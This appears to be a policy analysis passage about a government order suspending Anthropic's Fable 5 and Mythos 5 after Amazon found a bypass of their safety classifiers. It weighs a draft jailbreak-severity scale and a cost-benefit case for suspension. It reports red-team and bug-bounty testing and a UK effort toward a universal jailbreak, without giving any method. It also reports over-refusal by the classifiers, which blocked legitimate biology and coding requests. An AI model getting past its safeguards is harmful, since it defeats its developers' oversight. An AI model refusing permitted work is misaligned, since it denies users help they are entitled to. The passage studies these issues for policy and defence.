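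An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official was comparing the models' full abilities, whereas Anthropic was comparing the results in one report. This difference explains much of the disagreement, and both comparisons can be correct. The evidence therefore supports the claim that weaker models could produce the reported results, but no one can yet test whether they could do everything the bypass might have allowed.

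### Four criteria for judging a bypass

Software companies have an established scale for rating the severity of a vulnerability, but in June AI companies had none for rating ways around a model's safeguards. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that AI companies dispute the severity of outsiders' findings and decide alone how fast to respond. He was writing about the industry in general, but his criticism fits the government's complaint about Anthropic.

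Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table shows how they apply to what officials could have learned on 12 June.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence available on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Anthropic said that public models could do the same, which officials could have had tested |
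| Breadth | For how many different offensive tasks does it work? | Anthropic called it narrow, and thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no method that worked for everything |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the bypass into an attack? | Only people who had the report could judge |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find or obtain the method? | Amazon had not published it, but had found it within about two days of the launch |

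Under the draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, assessors score capability gain first. If a bypass gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the level is 0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, assessors add this score to the other three to get a level from 0 to 4, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. They may then raise the level, for example if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they may not lower it.

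The capability gain from a bypass depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious before the flaw became known in 2021, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects it. This approach applies the principle of marginal risk to safeguards, and it has the same weakness, which is that the baseline rises over time.

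The scale also favors Anthropic, its author. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the finding that led to Fable 5's shutdown would score zero. A bypass that helps nobody should get a low score, so this isn't a reason to reject the scale. But somebody other than the developer should measure the capability gain and test how far the method extends before giving a score of zero.

The Frontier Model Forum has since published its own version 1.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. This version keeps the four criteria, scores each from zero to three, and also gives capability gain the most weight. The forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. A common scale still wouldn't determine how a government should respond. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, recommends that the government collect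 reports of new bypasses in one place, assess how severe each bypass is, and base its response on that assessment.

### What officials could have known on 12 June

A fair judgement of the order has to leave out what people learned later. In July, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported finding no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning no method that gets the model to comply with a whole class of harmful requests. Officials could not have known this in June, and Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards before the July report.

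Officials knew that Amazon had found some way past the safeguards, and they had reason to take Amazon seriously. They could also have known that the safeguards were imperfect, because Anthropic had said so at launch. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had announced on 9 June that it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. But an external programme that paid people to break the safeguards had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing one. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

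Officials may also have had evidence that the public hasn't seen. Tom's Hardware cited a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about Fable 5. If the suspicion was well founded, it could justify a stronger response than Amazon's finding alone would. The government has published no evidence for it, so outsiders can't give it much weight.

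Some checks would have taken only days. Government testers could have given the tasks in Amazon's report to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and tried to use the bypass for harder tasks on Fable 5. A short suspension would have prevented misuse in the meantime. Suppose officials initially saw a 10 per cent chance of a serious new danger that would cause a loss of 1,000, and that each day without Fable 5 caused a loss of 3.

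| Length of suspension | Share of loss averted | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 18 days | 30% | 30 | 54 |

With these invented figures, officials should suspend the model for two days and then decide again. If the tests raise the probability to 50 per cent, officials should continue the suspension, because the other 16 days would avert a further 20 per cent of the loss, saving 100 at a cost of 48. If the tests lower the probability to 1 per cent, officials should end the suspension.

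A brief suspension was therefore defensible on the public evidence, especially because Anthropic could switch a hosted model off and on again. That evidence doesn't justify the length or breadth of the actual order. Amazon's finding is an especially weak reason to include Mythos 5. The users of Mythos 5 were selected partners who already had the model without the hacking safeguards, so a way past those safeguards gave them nothing new. The suspicion about Chinese access might explain why the order covered Mythos 5, but then officials should have been able to tell Anthropic what to fix.

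Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 export control law, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials have often used this power to control sales of computer chips to China, but never this broadly. Without a published standard, other developers couldn't tell whether their own models would face similar orders. The official who spoke to Axios said that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. This is a capability threshold, but it does little to help companies plan releases when it is unpublished.

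### What the stricter safeguards cost

Fable 5's safeguards already blocked a good deal of legitimate work before the recall. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

Even when classifiers interrupt only a small share of sessions, most of those interruptions can affect legitimate users. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 sessions are malicious, and that the classifiers interrupt 5,000, including all the malicious ones. Then 4,900 of the 5,000 interruptions, or 98 per cent, affect legitimate users. The disruption is limited because Opus 4.8 answers instead, and its answer will be good enough for many questions. It is greater for security staff and biologists, who need the strongest model for the subjects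 the classifiers cover. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse.

Anthropic trained another classifier to get the controls lifted, and said it blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also said that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, then, users lost some help with programming in return for protection against something that many other models could already do. The benefit would be larger if the classifier also stopped more dangerous uses of the same method.

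*Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses that the AI researcher Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board, reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding more than before. These complaints don't show how common the problem was. Anthropic promised to improve the classifier over the following weeks, but its announcement did not include how many more harmless requests the classifier would block. Readers would need that number to weigh the classifier's drawbacks against its benefits.
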